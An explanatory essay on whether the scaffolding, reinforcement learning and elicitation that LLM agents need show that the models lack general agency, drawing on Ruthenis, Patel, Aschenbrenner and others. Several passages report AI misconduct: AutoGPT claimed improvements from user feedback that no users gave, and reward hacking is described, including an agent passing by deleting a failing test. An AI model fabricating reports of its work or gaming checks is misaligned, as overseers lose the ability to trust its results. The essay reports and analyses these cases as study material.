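# Do scaffolding, costly reinforcement learning and elicitation tricks show that large language models lack general agency?

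## The dispute and the techniques it is about

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that read text and predict what comes next. Since 2023 developers have been turning them into agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. This has required a great deal of surrounding software, extra training and careful prompting, and people who follow the field disagree about whether the need for such help shows that LLMs lack general agency. General agency is the ability to keep pursuing a goal through long, unfamiliar tasks in many domains without step-by-step help. In March 2025 Thane Ruthenis, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argued in *A Bear Case* that the need for such help does show that LLMs lack general agency, and that there is "no seed of true autonomy/agency/generality within LLMs".

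Critics answer that developers use such work to bring out abilities a model already has, or that training and software can supply whatever agency the raw model lacks.

### From text to action

Base models, which are trained only to predict text, and chat models, which are further trained to follow instructions, both output only text. To open a file or send an email, they need a program that treats part of that text as commands. This program is called a scaffold, or a "harness" in many sources. The simplest scaffold, the minimal agent loop, gives the model a goal, runs the action it names, shows it the result, and repeats.

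For example, a date library might give February 2024 only 28 days, causing a test that expects 29 to fail. The loop sends the model the goal (make the test pass without changing the test file) and an instruction to include one shell command per reply, inside a marked block. The model first replies with a sentence about needing to see the failure, followed by the command that runs the tests. This reply is only text, so the loop has to find the command, run it, and add the output, "expected 29, got 28", to the end of the transcript.

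On the second turn, the model receives the whole transcript again, now longer, and replies with a command that prints the source file. By the third turn, the transcript includes the faulty line, which sets February to 28 days in every year. The model replaces that line with a leap-year rule, and the shell prints nothing. On the fourth turn, the model reruns the tests, and they pass. On the fifth, it replies with the agreed phrase for finishing, which stops the loop.

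The program here only ran commands and kept the transcript, and it contains no knowledge of tests or calendars. The model made every choice, including the choice to rerun the tests after the edit. It kept no memory between turns and instead reread the growing transcript on each call. If its third reply had edited the wrong file, only its own later replies could have corrected the mistake.

A working agent can be very small. The agent class in *mini-swe-agent* is about 100 lines of code, according to its listing on PyPI, Python's public package index. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025), a developer's reading of that code, adds that the agent's only tool is the command line and that it extracts commands from the model's ordinary prose. When the maintainers of SWE-bench, a set of software-repair problems, compare models, they run every model in this loop so that differences between scaffolds don't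 affect the scores.

### What fuller scaffolds add

Suppose a model has to replace the date library throughout 300 files. The transcript will exceed the context window, which is the most text the model can read at once, and a mistake in file 12 may go unnoticed until file 200. Developers use additional techniques to handle such cases.

| Part | What it does | In the 300-file job |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Asks a model for a list of steps before any action | Lists the modules and the order in which to convert them |
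| Memory | Saves notes outside the transcript and brings them back later | Records that two modules use an odd date format |
| Context compaction | Swaps older turns for a summary when the transcript gets long | Shrinks the work on forty files to a paragraph |
| Checker | Tests the work and sends failures back | Rejects a "finished" message while any test fails |
| Several agents | Splits the job among model instances with separate transcripts | Gives each module to one agent and the merging to another |

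These parts differ in where the thinking comes from. A planner is often the same model with a different prompt, so the plan still comes from the model's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour). In a workflow whose steps an engineer wrote in advance, the plan comes from the engineer. Both are called scaffolding, but they are quite different evidence about what the model can do by itself.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), defines an LLM-based agent as a pair, A = ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H the harness. It divides the harness into six parts: an observation interface, a context manager, a control loop, an action interface, a state store, and a layer for verification and governance. The minimal loop has crude versions of the first five and almost no verification or governance. By this definition, a model alone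 is not an agent, and an agent's performance depends on how the model and harness work together. The dispute is hard to settle partly because Ruthenis's claim is about the model, while most of the evidence comes from models combined with harnesses.

### AutoGPT in spring 2023

Ruthenis wrote that if LLMs had the seed of agency, even the most naive AutoGPT setup of early 2023 would have brought it out. The game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, and a similar program called BabyAGI appeared at about the same time. By 15 April, Kahn's article *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (2023) was already reporting experts' warnings about the trend.

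Both programs called GPT-4 in a loop. According to Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025), the first prompt gave the model a goal, such as making a seven-day meal plan, and asked for a to-do list, and later prompts had it work through the items one at a time. The lists were usually reasonable, but the model was less reliable at carrying them out.

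A reviewer at the technology site Tom's Hardware tried both programs that April. He asked AutoGPT for a three-page website for an invented company and specified that the company collects no user data. After about 45 minutes and dozens of steps, he had three pages, but one was a privacy policy that contradicted his instructions by listing the personal information the company would collect. When he asked for a Windows tutorial, AutoGPT wrote that it would test the draft on a sample group of users. About ten seconds later it reported improvements "based on the feedback received", although no users had tested the draft. BabyAGI had five tutorials to write, but it kept writing the first one, rewriting its list and starting again at number one until the reviewer stopped it.

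This is one person's experience over a few sessions, and the software was partly to blame. AutoGPT could ask the user only for permission to take its next step, and the reviewer admitted that his instructions lacked detail. But such problems were common enough that most people had abandoned both programs by the end of 2023, according to Understanding AI.

The same article offers a speculative explanation based on an older experiment. Around 2009 Stephane Ross, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a neural network to play a kart-racing game by imitating his own driving. It drove well for a few seconds, then drifted off the track. Ross had nearly always kept to the middle of the road, so his data contained few examples of returning to it. Each small error put the kart in a less familiar position, which made the next error more likely. A model that has learned mostly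 by imitating documents could fail in the same way, since few documents show an agent recovering from its own mistakes.

Even without that snowballing, small error rates compound over a long task. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and nothing repairs a failed step, a 50-step task succeeds about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). At 99% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. So a modest gain in reliability, or in noticing and fixing mistakes, can turn an agent that usually fails into a useful one. AutoGPT's failures would be expected whether GPT-4 lacked some essential ingredient of agency or had it but made too many mistakes.

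AutoGPT also had more scaffolding than its reputation suggests. It could search the web, store files and hand work to sub-agents, and at each step it printed thoughts, reasoning, a plan and a round of self-criticism. By comparison, mini-swe-agent has a command line and about 100 lines of code.

### Reinforcement learning

Ross fixed his kart by letting the network drive while he supplied the correct steering, so that the data came to include recoveries. Nobody can do that by hand for every mistake an LLM might make. Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning replaces the human corrector with a score. The model tries tasks, and training changes its weights to make rewarded attempts more likely. One round goes roughly like this:

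1. The training program picks a task, say the leap-year bug.
2. The model attempts it several times, perhaps eight, each attempt being a full run of the agent loop.
3. A scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, r.
4. The program adjusts the weights so that the outputs in better-than-average attempts become more likely and those in worse-than-average attempts less likely.

Then it picks another task, and so on through many thousands.

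The scoring rule is the hard part of reinforcement learning (RL). OpenAI developed RL from human feedback before it released ChatGPT in 2022. In this method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic check instead. The reward r is 1 if the check confirms success, such as a correct answer or a passed test, and 0 otherwise. The average reward is then the success rate, which training pushes up.

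If two of the eight attempts at the leap-year bug pass, the average reward is 0.25. The two successes are 0.75 above the average and the six failures are 0.25 below it, so the update favours whatever the successes did. If all eight fail, every r is 0, no attempt differs from the average, and the model learns nothing from the task. This is why Understanding AI says that RL works only when the model already succeeds some of the time. RL is expensive because a long attempt may take dozens of model calls and yields a single 0 or 1. The reward also reflects only what the check covers, so an attempt that deletes the failing test may earn r = 1 too, unless someone has guarded against it.

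AI companies spent a growing share of their training budgets on this later stage during 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had trained on mathematics and programming problems with answers that software could check. As training went on, the model wrote more and more text before answering, which DeepSeek attributed to the training itself rather than to outside adjustment.

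### Elicitation

Ruthenis's third target is what he calls "galaxy-brained" ways to draw knowledge out of LLMs. The usual term is elicitation, which covers any method intended to make a model show an ability it already has. A latent capability is an ability that the model's weights support but its ordinary behaviour does not show.

Prompting takes the fewest resources. When someone adds "think step by step" to a mathematics question, the model writes out intermediate steps and gets the answer right more often, with no change to its weights. With repeated sampling, a developer has the model write twenty separate fixes for the leap-year bug, runs the tests on each, and keeps one that passes. The model is no better at any single attempt, and the developer relies on the tests to choose. Researchers report such results as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct.

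Small-data fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, by training the model on, say, a thousand worked solutions. A thousand examples can hardly teach mathematics from nothing, so a large jump in scores afterwards suggests, but does not prove, that the model already had most of the skill. As the training grows, it gets harder to tell whether it brought out a skill or taught one, and RL is a borderline case.

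### Two things people mean by agency

Agency can mean competence at long, unfamiliar tasks, whoever sets them. It can also mean having goals of one's own, or starting on things unasked. A system could have either without the other. For example, a contractor who could finish any year-long project but never proposed one would have the competence without goals of their own.

The dispute is mainly about competence. Ruthenis defines genuine agency as "remaining on-target across long inferential distances", even when a task becomes very complex to describe using the patterns the model memorised. This definition doesn't require a system to want anything. His examples of failure are coding agents that break down as a codebase grows and game-playing agents that get stuck in loops.

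Self-set goals enter the dispute partly through vocabulary. Ruthenis combines autonomy, agency and generality in a single phrase, and Raemon (2025), in *AI "Agent" Scaffolds*, a short glossary entry on the AI Alignment Forum, warns that scaffolded LLMs "don't obviously have goals of their own". Setting one's own goals also overlaps with competence itself. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) holds that any autonomous system pursues goals that its designer or evolution gave it, while an agent proper can develop further goals, as a capuchin monkey does when it learns from its peers to crack things open with a stone to get food. Competence includes setting goals of that modest kind, since nobody finishes a long project without setting subgoals, but it does not require a goal that serves no assignment.

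There is little evidence about goals of that stronger kind. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes LLM agents running without any task. Their behaviour was not random and differed between models, and in 18 runs no agent tried to persist beyond the end of its session. Eighteen runs are too few to rule much out, and the result is not evidence about whether the same models could finish a month's work if asked.

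Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose breaking agency into three parts that researchers could measure separately from intelligence. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences and decision patterns across tasks. Independent operation is how far it can proceed without human oversight, making reasonable assumptions instead of repeatedly asking for clarification. Goal persistence is how well it keeps pursuing a goal, changing strategy when its first approach fails. They suggest measuring each part by applying a linear probe, a simple classifier, to the model's internal activations, and then adjusting the activations to strengthen or weaken that trait. They say the proposal still needs empirical validation, and they do not claim that three dimensions are enough.

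The scheme helps with cases like BabyAGI, which ran without asking permission until somebody stopped it but could not get from its first tutorial to its second. It had a lot of independence and hardly any goal persistence. However, none of the scheme's three parts covers unfamiliar tasks or breadth across domains, and general agency needs both. Boddy and Joseph also point out that existing agent benchmarks mostly score task completion, so the score alone does not show whether a failure came from weak reasoning or from losing track of the goal.

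## The case that needing this help shows agency is missing

Ruthenis makes his argument in a few lines near the end of *A Bear Case*. As a list of premises and a conclusion, it looks like this:

1. Developers keep building more contrived scaffolds, and these yield almost no improvement.
2. They spend more and more on RL training, and the results fail to generalise.
3. They invent elaborate ways of eliciting knowledge from LLMs, and these produce nothing of value.
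4. If LLMs had a seed of agency, the most naive AutoGPT setup of early 2023 would have brought it out. It did not.
5. Therefore LLMs contain no seed of autonomy, agency or generality.

The fourth premise would be weak on its own, because anyone could blame AutoGPT's failures on hasty software. The first three premises counter that explanation, because developers had two more years, much more money and better models, and in Ruthenis's view still achieved little. He claims only that all this is "strong evidence" for the conclusion.

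The list contains two separate complaints, that LLMs need help and that the help doesn't work. A scaffold that worked very well would still be help, but it would make the first premise false. Other sceptics have reached conclusions close to Ruthenis's through their own arguments, and most of them accept that the help works up to a point.

### Points, neighbourhoods and templates

Ruthenis adapted his picture of what an LLM learns from another LessWrong writer, Cole Wyeth. In this picture, every possible problem is a location in a space, with similar problems close together. A person who understands a subject covers a connected region and can usually solve nearby problems. Ruthenis thinks an LLM covers scattered points, which are the problems whose solutions appear in its training data, and a small neighbourhood around each.

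This would explain why a model can do one task very well and fail at a very similar one, even when any human who could do the first could also do the second. Ruthenis rejects the common defence that humans have odd gaps too, because the gaps he has in mind are between neighbouring tasks in a single domain.

Ruthenis accepts that models generalise somewhat, but he thinks people greatly overestimate how much, because they have a poor grasp of which solutions the training data contains. That may be right, but it makes his view hard to test from outside. Whenever a model solves a problem that looks new, he can suppose that something close to it was in the data.

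This picture becomes an argument about agency when the task is long. The learned solutions act as templates, and a job usually starts out close to one of them. For example, a request to replace the date library in 300 files resembles many rewrites that programmers have published. But by file 150, the work might include two modules with an odd date format, a workaround for one of them, and a test that should keep failing until file 210. No template covers that combination, so the model has to represent it as a growing list of exceptions to the templates it has. Ruthenis expects the model to lose direction as the list grows. He thinks newer models have more templates than GPT-3.5, the 2022 model behind the first ChatGPT, but that this only delays the breakdown.

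A model with a compact general method would behave differently. Suppose one pupil learns to multiply by memorising a table of products. The table needs 8,100 entries for ordered pairs of two-digit numbers and 810,000 for pairs of three-digit numbers, and each further digit makes it a hundred times larger. Another pupil learns long multiplication, which takes a page of rules and works for numbers of any length. As long as the questions use short numbers, a teacher may not be able to tell the two pupils apart.

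Ruthenis had expected reasoning models, which use RL to learn to write out long working before they answer, to find something like the rules of long multiplication, which work on numbers of any length. In the discussion under his essay, he wrote that they seem instead to have a fixed reasoning horizon, and that OpenAI had to scale up from its o1 model to o3 to extend it. He expects the same of agents. Replying to Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who thinks that varied RL environments will produce general agency, he granted that RL would bring some transfer to new tasks. But he predicted that each extension of the horizon would take steeply, perhaps exponentially, more computing power. This is a milder claim than his second premise, that RL fails to generalise. Since he expects successful runs to get longer, longer runs don't refute him by themselves, and how much more computing power each extension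 takes matters more.

### Help from the user

Some of the help Ruthenis describes comes from users rather than engineers. He calls this eisegesis, which means reading one's own ideas into a text. Someone who brainstorms with an LLM and picks the one good suggestion out of ten supplies only about 3.3 bits of information (log₂ 10). Ruthenis thinks this small contribution is essential. He claims that LLMs, left alone, pick out the good idea no more often than chance.

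Ruthenis applies this to three reports of AI systems producing innovations. In one, most of the improvement turned out to be reward hacking, in which the system exploited the scoring instead of solving the problem. In another, scientists gave the model a problem they already knew could yield an easy discovery, then picked the correct hypothesis from its list. He estimates that choosing the problem is about 90% of the work. In the last, the model wrote research plans with steps comparable to inventing a theory of everything.

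He treats benchmarks similarly. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, tests how long a task AI agents can complete. Before looking at these tests, he guessed that something would make them easier than real work. He then found METR's own list of systematic differences between the tests and the real world, and took it as confirmation because a clean environment leaves less room for error. But he had also guessed at several other flaws, including leaked problems and prompts that gave the answer away, so it isn't very surprising that one guess was right.

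### Whether more help could add up to agency

In the comments, Ruthenis responded to the objection that developers could keep adding small improvements until an LLM became an agent. He said this works only for certain kinds of search. Evolution can turn any organism into any other through small changes to its genome, and machine learning can move between programs through small changes to a network's weights. He argued that human engineers had no such path from the carriage to the aeroplane.

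A critic responded by pointing to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants cut the training time by a factor of 15 using 21 innovations, which touched nearly every part of the system. Ruthenis later withdrew the claim that technology has no continuous space of designs, but kept the prediction that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will come from a line of research currently out of favour.

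He is less definite on this point in his essay than in his comments. In the essay, he allows that the missing piece may be "a slight tweak to the LLM architecture". If a slight tweak is enough, present models already have most of what an agent needs, and "no seed" is a strange description of them.

### A script that runs out

One commenter compares heavily scaffolded LLMs to the Egyptian army in the 1973 war with Israel. Egyptian commanders scripted their units' movements in advance and drilled them exhaustively. While the script lasted, the army fought as if it had capable officers, because nobody on the ground had to make complex decisions and coordinate them with other units. When the script ran out, the army lost cohesion and became vulnerable to Israeli counterattacks. The commenter admits that this massively simplifies the history.

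An engineer can do the same for an LLM. Suppose a job requires writing and debugging code, and the model is reliable at the first but hopeless at the second. The engineer selects jobs with only easy bugs, breaks the debugging into small prompts, has the model try many times, and passes whatever is left to a person. The system now earns money doing the whole job, though the model still can't debug. The engineer has to write another script for each new type of job. The commenter suggests that building such a script for oneself is a large part of what people mean by agency.

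This argument does not need Ruthenis's first premise. The Egyptian gains were real, and so are the gains from scaffolds, but neither extends beyond what the script covers. The argument also applies only to scaffolds that contain a script. Another participant replied that general-purpose software can help with a very wide range of tasks, as a text editor helps a programmer, and that eyes are a sort of scaffold for people. He proposed testing the scaffolded model on tasks drawn at random from everything people do with their minds. By this standard, the minimal agent loop is general-purpose, unlike a workflow that an engineer wrote in advance.

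### Work that nobody can hand over

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is pessimistic about LLMs for a somewhat different reason. He thinks they cannot handle many layers of interconnected ideas that are specific to one situation and absent from the internet. The model's weights can't contain such knowledge, so it has to go into the context window. Byrnes expects models to struggle more, "now and forever", as a job requires more such knowledge.

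Anyone who builds a company or a large piece of software accumulates a lot of knowledge like this, including who does what, which constraints apply, and why one component depends on another. Byrnes therefore distinguishes long tasks that one worker could hand to the next from long tasks that depend on one worker's accumulated understanding. A relay of programmers, each working for an hour and leaving a page of notes, could probably convert the 300 files. They would do badly at running a young company, because each newcomer would need months to rebuild the founder's understanding.

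Byrnes wouldn't be very surprised to see LLMs succeed at a long task if nearly everything they needed at each step was on the internet. A week of successful autonomous coding would therefore count more against Ruthenis's view than against Byrnes's. But Byrnes's view is easy to defend after the fact, because almost any completed project can look in hindsight like something a relay of workers could have done. To test it fairly, an evaluator would have to choose in advance tasks that would fail if a new worker took over partway through.

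### Whether there is a lasting agent at all

The context window matters in another way to Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, who argue that LLM agents are not agents in the normal sense. They set out four conditions that anything must meet before it makes sense to discuss its plans or goals:

- Identifiability: an observer can tell the agent apart from its surroundings and from other agents.
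- Continuity: it remains the same agent through a single run.
- Persistence: it remains the same agent from one run to another, and small disturbances don't dissolve it.
- Consistency: its descriptions, aims and actions do not contradict one another.

They argue that LLMs have four properties that undermine these conditions. An LLM is stateless, meaning it stores nothing between calls. It is stochastic, so the same prompt can produce different answers. It is sensitive to wording, so a small change in phrasing can greatly change its behaviour. And it interacts with the world only through tokens, the units of text it reads and writes, which can lose information or introduce ambiguity.

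They argue that memory and tools do not remove the problem. Adding the history of a conversation to each prompt makes the agent seem to persist, but the persistence depends on how someone selects and summarises that history. In the 300-file job, suppose a summary leaves out the decision to treat two modules differently. The next call goes to a model with the same weights but no record of that decision.

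Perrier and Bennett are right about the mechanism, but their conclusion is mostly about identity. The model that repaired the leap-year bug was also stateless, and it finished the job. If the agent is the model plus its harness, as Guo, Hao and colleagues define it, the agent has a state, stored in the harness. Ruthenis's definition of agency requires a system to stay on target, but not to be one lasting thing. Statelessness matters for competence when the stored text is a poor substitute for memory, which is more likely on a long job. Perrier and Bennett treat agency as a matter of degree. They do not oppose using LLM agents, and want developers to measure these properties before, during and after deployment.

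### No learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, bases his argument on how a human employee improves over six months. In a June 2025 essay, he described spending more than a hundred hours building small LLM tools for his production work, such as cleaning up transcripts and choosing clips. He rated the models five out of ten on these tasks, which he found impressive, but complained that they did not improve with practice the way his human editors had.

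Patel compared refining a prompt to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practised. Nobody learns the instrument this way, however good the notes become, and Patel thinks that refining a prompt has the same limits.

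*Teaching AI to learn* (2026), an article in the AI publication Transformer, explains the technical obstacle. A model learns when its weights change, and developers change them in large batches before release. Telling a model in a chat that it did well does not change its weights. If developers simply trained it on each new experience, the changes would overwrite what it already knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Models lack continual learning, the ability to keep adding knowledge without losing the old.

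Models do learn something within a session. Patel found that after he had rewritten several paragraphs of a draft, the model began to make good suggestions for the next one. That understanding disappeared when the session ended. Summaries helped only partly. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo a hard-won optimisation after the session was compacted into a summary that left out the reason for it. So Patel's evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Ruthenis's. Models improve when corrected, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that there is nothing to build on, but the improvement doesn't last.

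Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel about continual learning when he appeared on the podcast later in 2025. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) also quotes him as saying that 2020 to 2025 was an "age of scaling" and that the field is now returning to an age of research. That is a judgement about what further progress will take, and one can accept it without thinking that LLMs have no agency.

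People at Anthropic were more hopeful. In August 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning is less difficult than it seems, and the researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In August 2026 *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, an essay on groups of AI agents, still described continual learning as a missing capability. According to the essay, developers compensate with increasingly complex harnesses that insert stored text files into the agent's context, but the harnesses sometimes bring up irrelevant memories. This is close to Ruthenis's first premise, except that the harnesses help somewhat.

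Patel published two more essays on the subject in June 2026, which bear on the second premise, about RL. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* he estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions. Even 10 trillion would be 50,000 times as much. He argues that RL adds to the data models need. A model may need hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, and for every skill at least hundreds of human experts write examples and marking schemes. If models had a general ability to learn, developers presumably wouldn't have to pay lawyers and consultants to demonstrate each kind of document.

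In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel asks why models have improved so much more slowly at using ordinary computer programs than at coding. The tasks are verifiable, since a program can easily check, for example, whether an order went through. But developers can't send a thousand copies of an agent through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would block them. The tasks lack what he calls grindability, which means that many copies can attempt an identical task in a simulator that resets. Developers can build copies of websites with a lot of labour, but they can't build a resettable copy of an election or a new business, where one attempt may take years.

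Patel acknowledges the opposing view. Developers are betting that training on enough varied tasks will produce a general ability to solve problems, including an ability to learn within a session. If context windows grew large enough to hold six months of work, the weights might never need to change. Patel calls this an open empirical question. He is doubtful partly because Amodei remarked that models trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that RL on short tasks may not generalise to long tasks, though he concedes that he may be reading too much into it.

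Others also object that models stop learning, but disagree about the remedy. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital podcast episode from October 2026, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says that LLMs represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating what it knows. They think catastrophic forgetting can be cured and have founded a company to build agents that learn continually, which gives them a commercial interest in the diagnosis. Byrnes does not believe anyone can turn the later training of LLMs into real continual learning.

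### Second thoughts

In the original essay, Ruthenis wrote that he was not fully committed to his model and had "nagging doubts" about whether he was the one resisting the evidence. He added that if AI solved mathematics, he would not know how to estimate the consequences, and the rest of his predictions might fail. In a September 2025 comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), he agreed that AI was progressing rapidly but said he was surer than ever that LLMs would not scale to AGI. He still gave about a 20% chance to a group of outcomes in which LLMs become a transformative technology or lead to catastrophe.

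Early in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected it by 2030 and thought it could come as early as 2027. Mathematics was a large part of why he changed his mind. He cites OpenAI's announcement that a model had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous open questions, in 88 hours. He also cites METR's finding, after three months inside Anthropic, that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of its use of AI.

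It isn't clear that this meets Ruthenis's condition. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI research doesn't depend nearly as much on such questions. Companies mostly want to know which training recipe gives better results, and a persistent system that combines ideas from neighbouring fields can make a lot of progress on that.

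In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still argues that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. He also says they are worse than humans at almost everything, and calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. But he no longer believes that the learning deficit puts AGI far off. He now expects systems that are narrowly good at AI research to help produce successors that are general in the way humans are.

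## The case that this help unlocks abilities already present

Ruthenis treats the work that goes into LLM agents as a substitute for an ability the models lack. Others think this work removes obstacles to using abilities the models already have. In their view, a model learns far more from predicting text than it shows when simply asked a question, and developers then have to find out how to make it use what it has learned.

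### Unhobbling

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave this view its best-known name, "unhobbling". In *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the first chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that models are "hobbled" by default in obvious ways, and he used "unhobbling" for the fixes. His main example was mathematics. Even a good mathematician would do badly if they had to answer a hard problem with the first thing that came to mind, and people used LLMs this way until about 2022. Step-by-step prompting fixed this by letting the model work through the problem in writing before answering.

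Aschenbrenner put RL from human feedback, tools, longer context windows and scaffolds in the same category. On SWE-bench, GPT-4 solved about 2% of the problems by itself and 14% to 23% inside the coding agent Devin. He also cited METR's tests on a set of agent tasks, where GPT-4's base model scored 5%, the released version scored 20%, and better fine-tuning, tools and scaffolding had raised the score to nearly 40% by mid-2024. The METR figures suit his argument especially well because the tasks called for some agency and the base model stayed the same.

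Aschenbrenner expected long autonomous work to come next. He estimated that models in 2024 could make coherent use of only hundreds of tokens of reasoning, equivalent to a few minutes' thought if a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, as he assumed. At that rate, a 40-hour week comes to 240,000 tokens, and a project of several months to millions. He thought models already reasoned quite well token by token, and mostly lacked a few skills for keeping going, such as noticing errors, making plans and trying another approach. He thought a small amount of RL might teach them these skills. By 2027 he expected something like a "drop-in remote worker".

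He admitted that models producing long outputs went off course or got stuck, that a real agent would probably need a somewhat better base model than GPT-4, and that unhobbling might not get beyond expert chatbots. The skills he thought were missing are close to what Ruthenis means by agency. Although the two men largely agreed about what models couldn't do, they disagreed about how much it would take to fix this.

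The word "unhobbling" also covers two different kinds of help. A scratchpad lets a model use what its weights already hold, while a web browser gives it information they never held, so only gains from the scratchpad are good evidence of a latent capability.

### Help measured in training compute

Six months before Aschenbrenner's essay, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, had tried to put numbers on such gains. Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a knowledge test may represent very different amounts of progress. They therefore asked how much more training would have produced the same improvement, and called the answer the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). The calculation has four steps:

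1. Take a model trained with an amount of computation C, and measure its score without the enhancement, p.
2. Measure the score of a model with the same C and the enhancement, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training computation that an unenhanced model would need to reach p*.
4. Divide: CEG = C′/C.

Google trained each size of its PaLM model on the same 780 billion tokens, so the training computation was proportional to the number of weights. Researchers gave the 62-billion-weight model some worked examples of step-by-step reasoning and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The examples raised its score by more than a switch to the 540-billion-weight model would have, even though the larger model took about nine times as much computation to train. The examples required no further training, but each answer took up to ten times as much computation because the model wrote more.

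Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 5, meaning they improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some had a CEG above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. This is the best quantitative argument for the unlocking view, because if 1% more training improves a model as much as five times the training would, the original training had presumably already produced most of the skill.

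A few solved examples in the prompt also tended to help large models a lot but small models only a little. If the examples themselves supplied the skill, they should have helped models of every size.

The figures are much less precise than they look, however. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results rather than running experiments. They point out that the largest PaLM model was trained too little for its size, so the ninefold figure is probably too high, and data from newer models gave smaller gains. The ratio also becomes very large on tests where extra training barely helps. One estimate for a mathematics model was 1.2 million, and they considered some of the results in that set implausible. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, a follow-up on LessWrong, lists the metric among its serious limitations, along with its own reliance on an ill-defined "average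 task".

Many of the gains were narrow too. Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, had a CEG above 20 on some mathematics and factual tests. It showed no significant gain on translation, although one of its tools was a translator.

The measure mostly fails for agents. A bare language model can't run code or browse the web, so no amount of extra training would bring it up to p*, and C′ doesn't exist. Davidson and colleagues could give a figure for only one kind of agent, based on a scaffold called LATS that explores a tree of possible actions. With LATS, GPT-3.5 beat a simply prompted GPT-4 on short programming problems, which implied a CEG above 10, at about 80 times the running cost. Performance on short programming problems is little evidence of whether an agent can stay on course through a long job. The survey is good evidence that cheap help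 brought large gains in 2023, but it provides very little evidence about general agency.

### What predicting people's text might teach

A commenter under *A Bear Case* argued that a model could learn agency by predicting text. What people write depends on how they think, including how they notice their own mistakes and pursue distant goals, so a model that predicted their writing well enough would have to contain many of the same processes. The commenter thought that LLM agents had failed so far because models had not yet reached this point.

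A programmer converting the 300 files might write in her working notes, at file 150, that she is going back to the two modules she skipped. A model can predict this if it has tracked her plan, but not if it has learned only how programmers usually write.

Ruthenis agreed that a perfect predictor would need to have learned agency. But he thought real training would get nowhere near perfection, because memorising more facts is an easier way to improve predictions. An invented example shows how this could happen. Prediction error is measured in bits. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of 1/16 has an error of 4 bits on that word, and at a probability of 1/2 the error is 1 bit. Suppose that in every 1,000 words, only five depend on the writer's long-term plan, and that understanding the plan cuts the error on each from 4 bits to 1, a total reduction of 15 bits. Suppose also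 that learning more facts reduces the error by 0.3 bits on each of 100 words, or 30 bits in total. If both took the same amount of training, learning facts would improve predictions more until the useful facts ran out.

The commenter replied that signs of agency are almost everywhere in text, and that general rules usually take up less of a model's capacity than memorised cases. Models learn approximate addition, for example, instead of storing every sum.

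The reply is most convincing for short-range planning, because many documents require a reader to follow short plans. It is less convincing for long projects, since few documents record months of work step by step, and a text predictor may be as bad at recovering from its own errors as Ross's kart was. A base model has probably learned a fair amount about how people pursue goals, but this argument alone doesn't establish that it could pursue a goal for long.

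### Nesov's challenge

Ruthenis added that if LLMs were going to acquire agency from text, he would have expected it to appear by GPT-4. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong user, asked how Ruthenis could know it hadn't. Nesov said experiments with repeated sampling had made him very suspicious of treating a failure to elicit an ability as evidence that it is absent.

Nesov's main example was long reasoning. It wasn't obvious that models could do this, or easy to get them to do it, until developers applied RL to problems with checkable answers. The s1 paper then produced similar behaviour by fine-tuning on only 1,000 worked examples. Nesov concluded that RL had mostly elicited the ability rather than taught it from nothing. He suspected that many other abilities were "buried just beneath the surface" and could be elicited with the right reward.

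If Nesov is right about s1, Ruthenis's reasoning would have given the wrong answer in a real case. In 2023, someone could have argued that LLMs had no capacity for long reasoning because nobody had elicited it. But finding one hidden ability doesn't make it likely that LLMs have any other particular hidden ability, and Nesov conceded that base models might have learned agency unusually badly.

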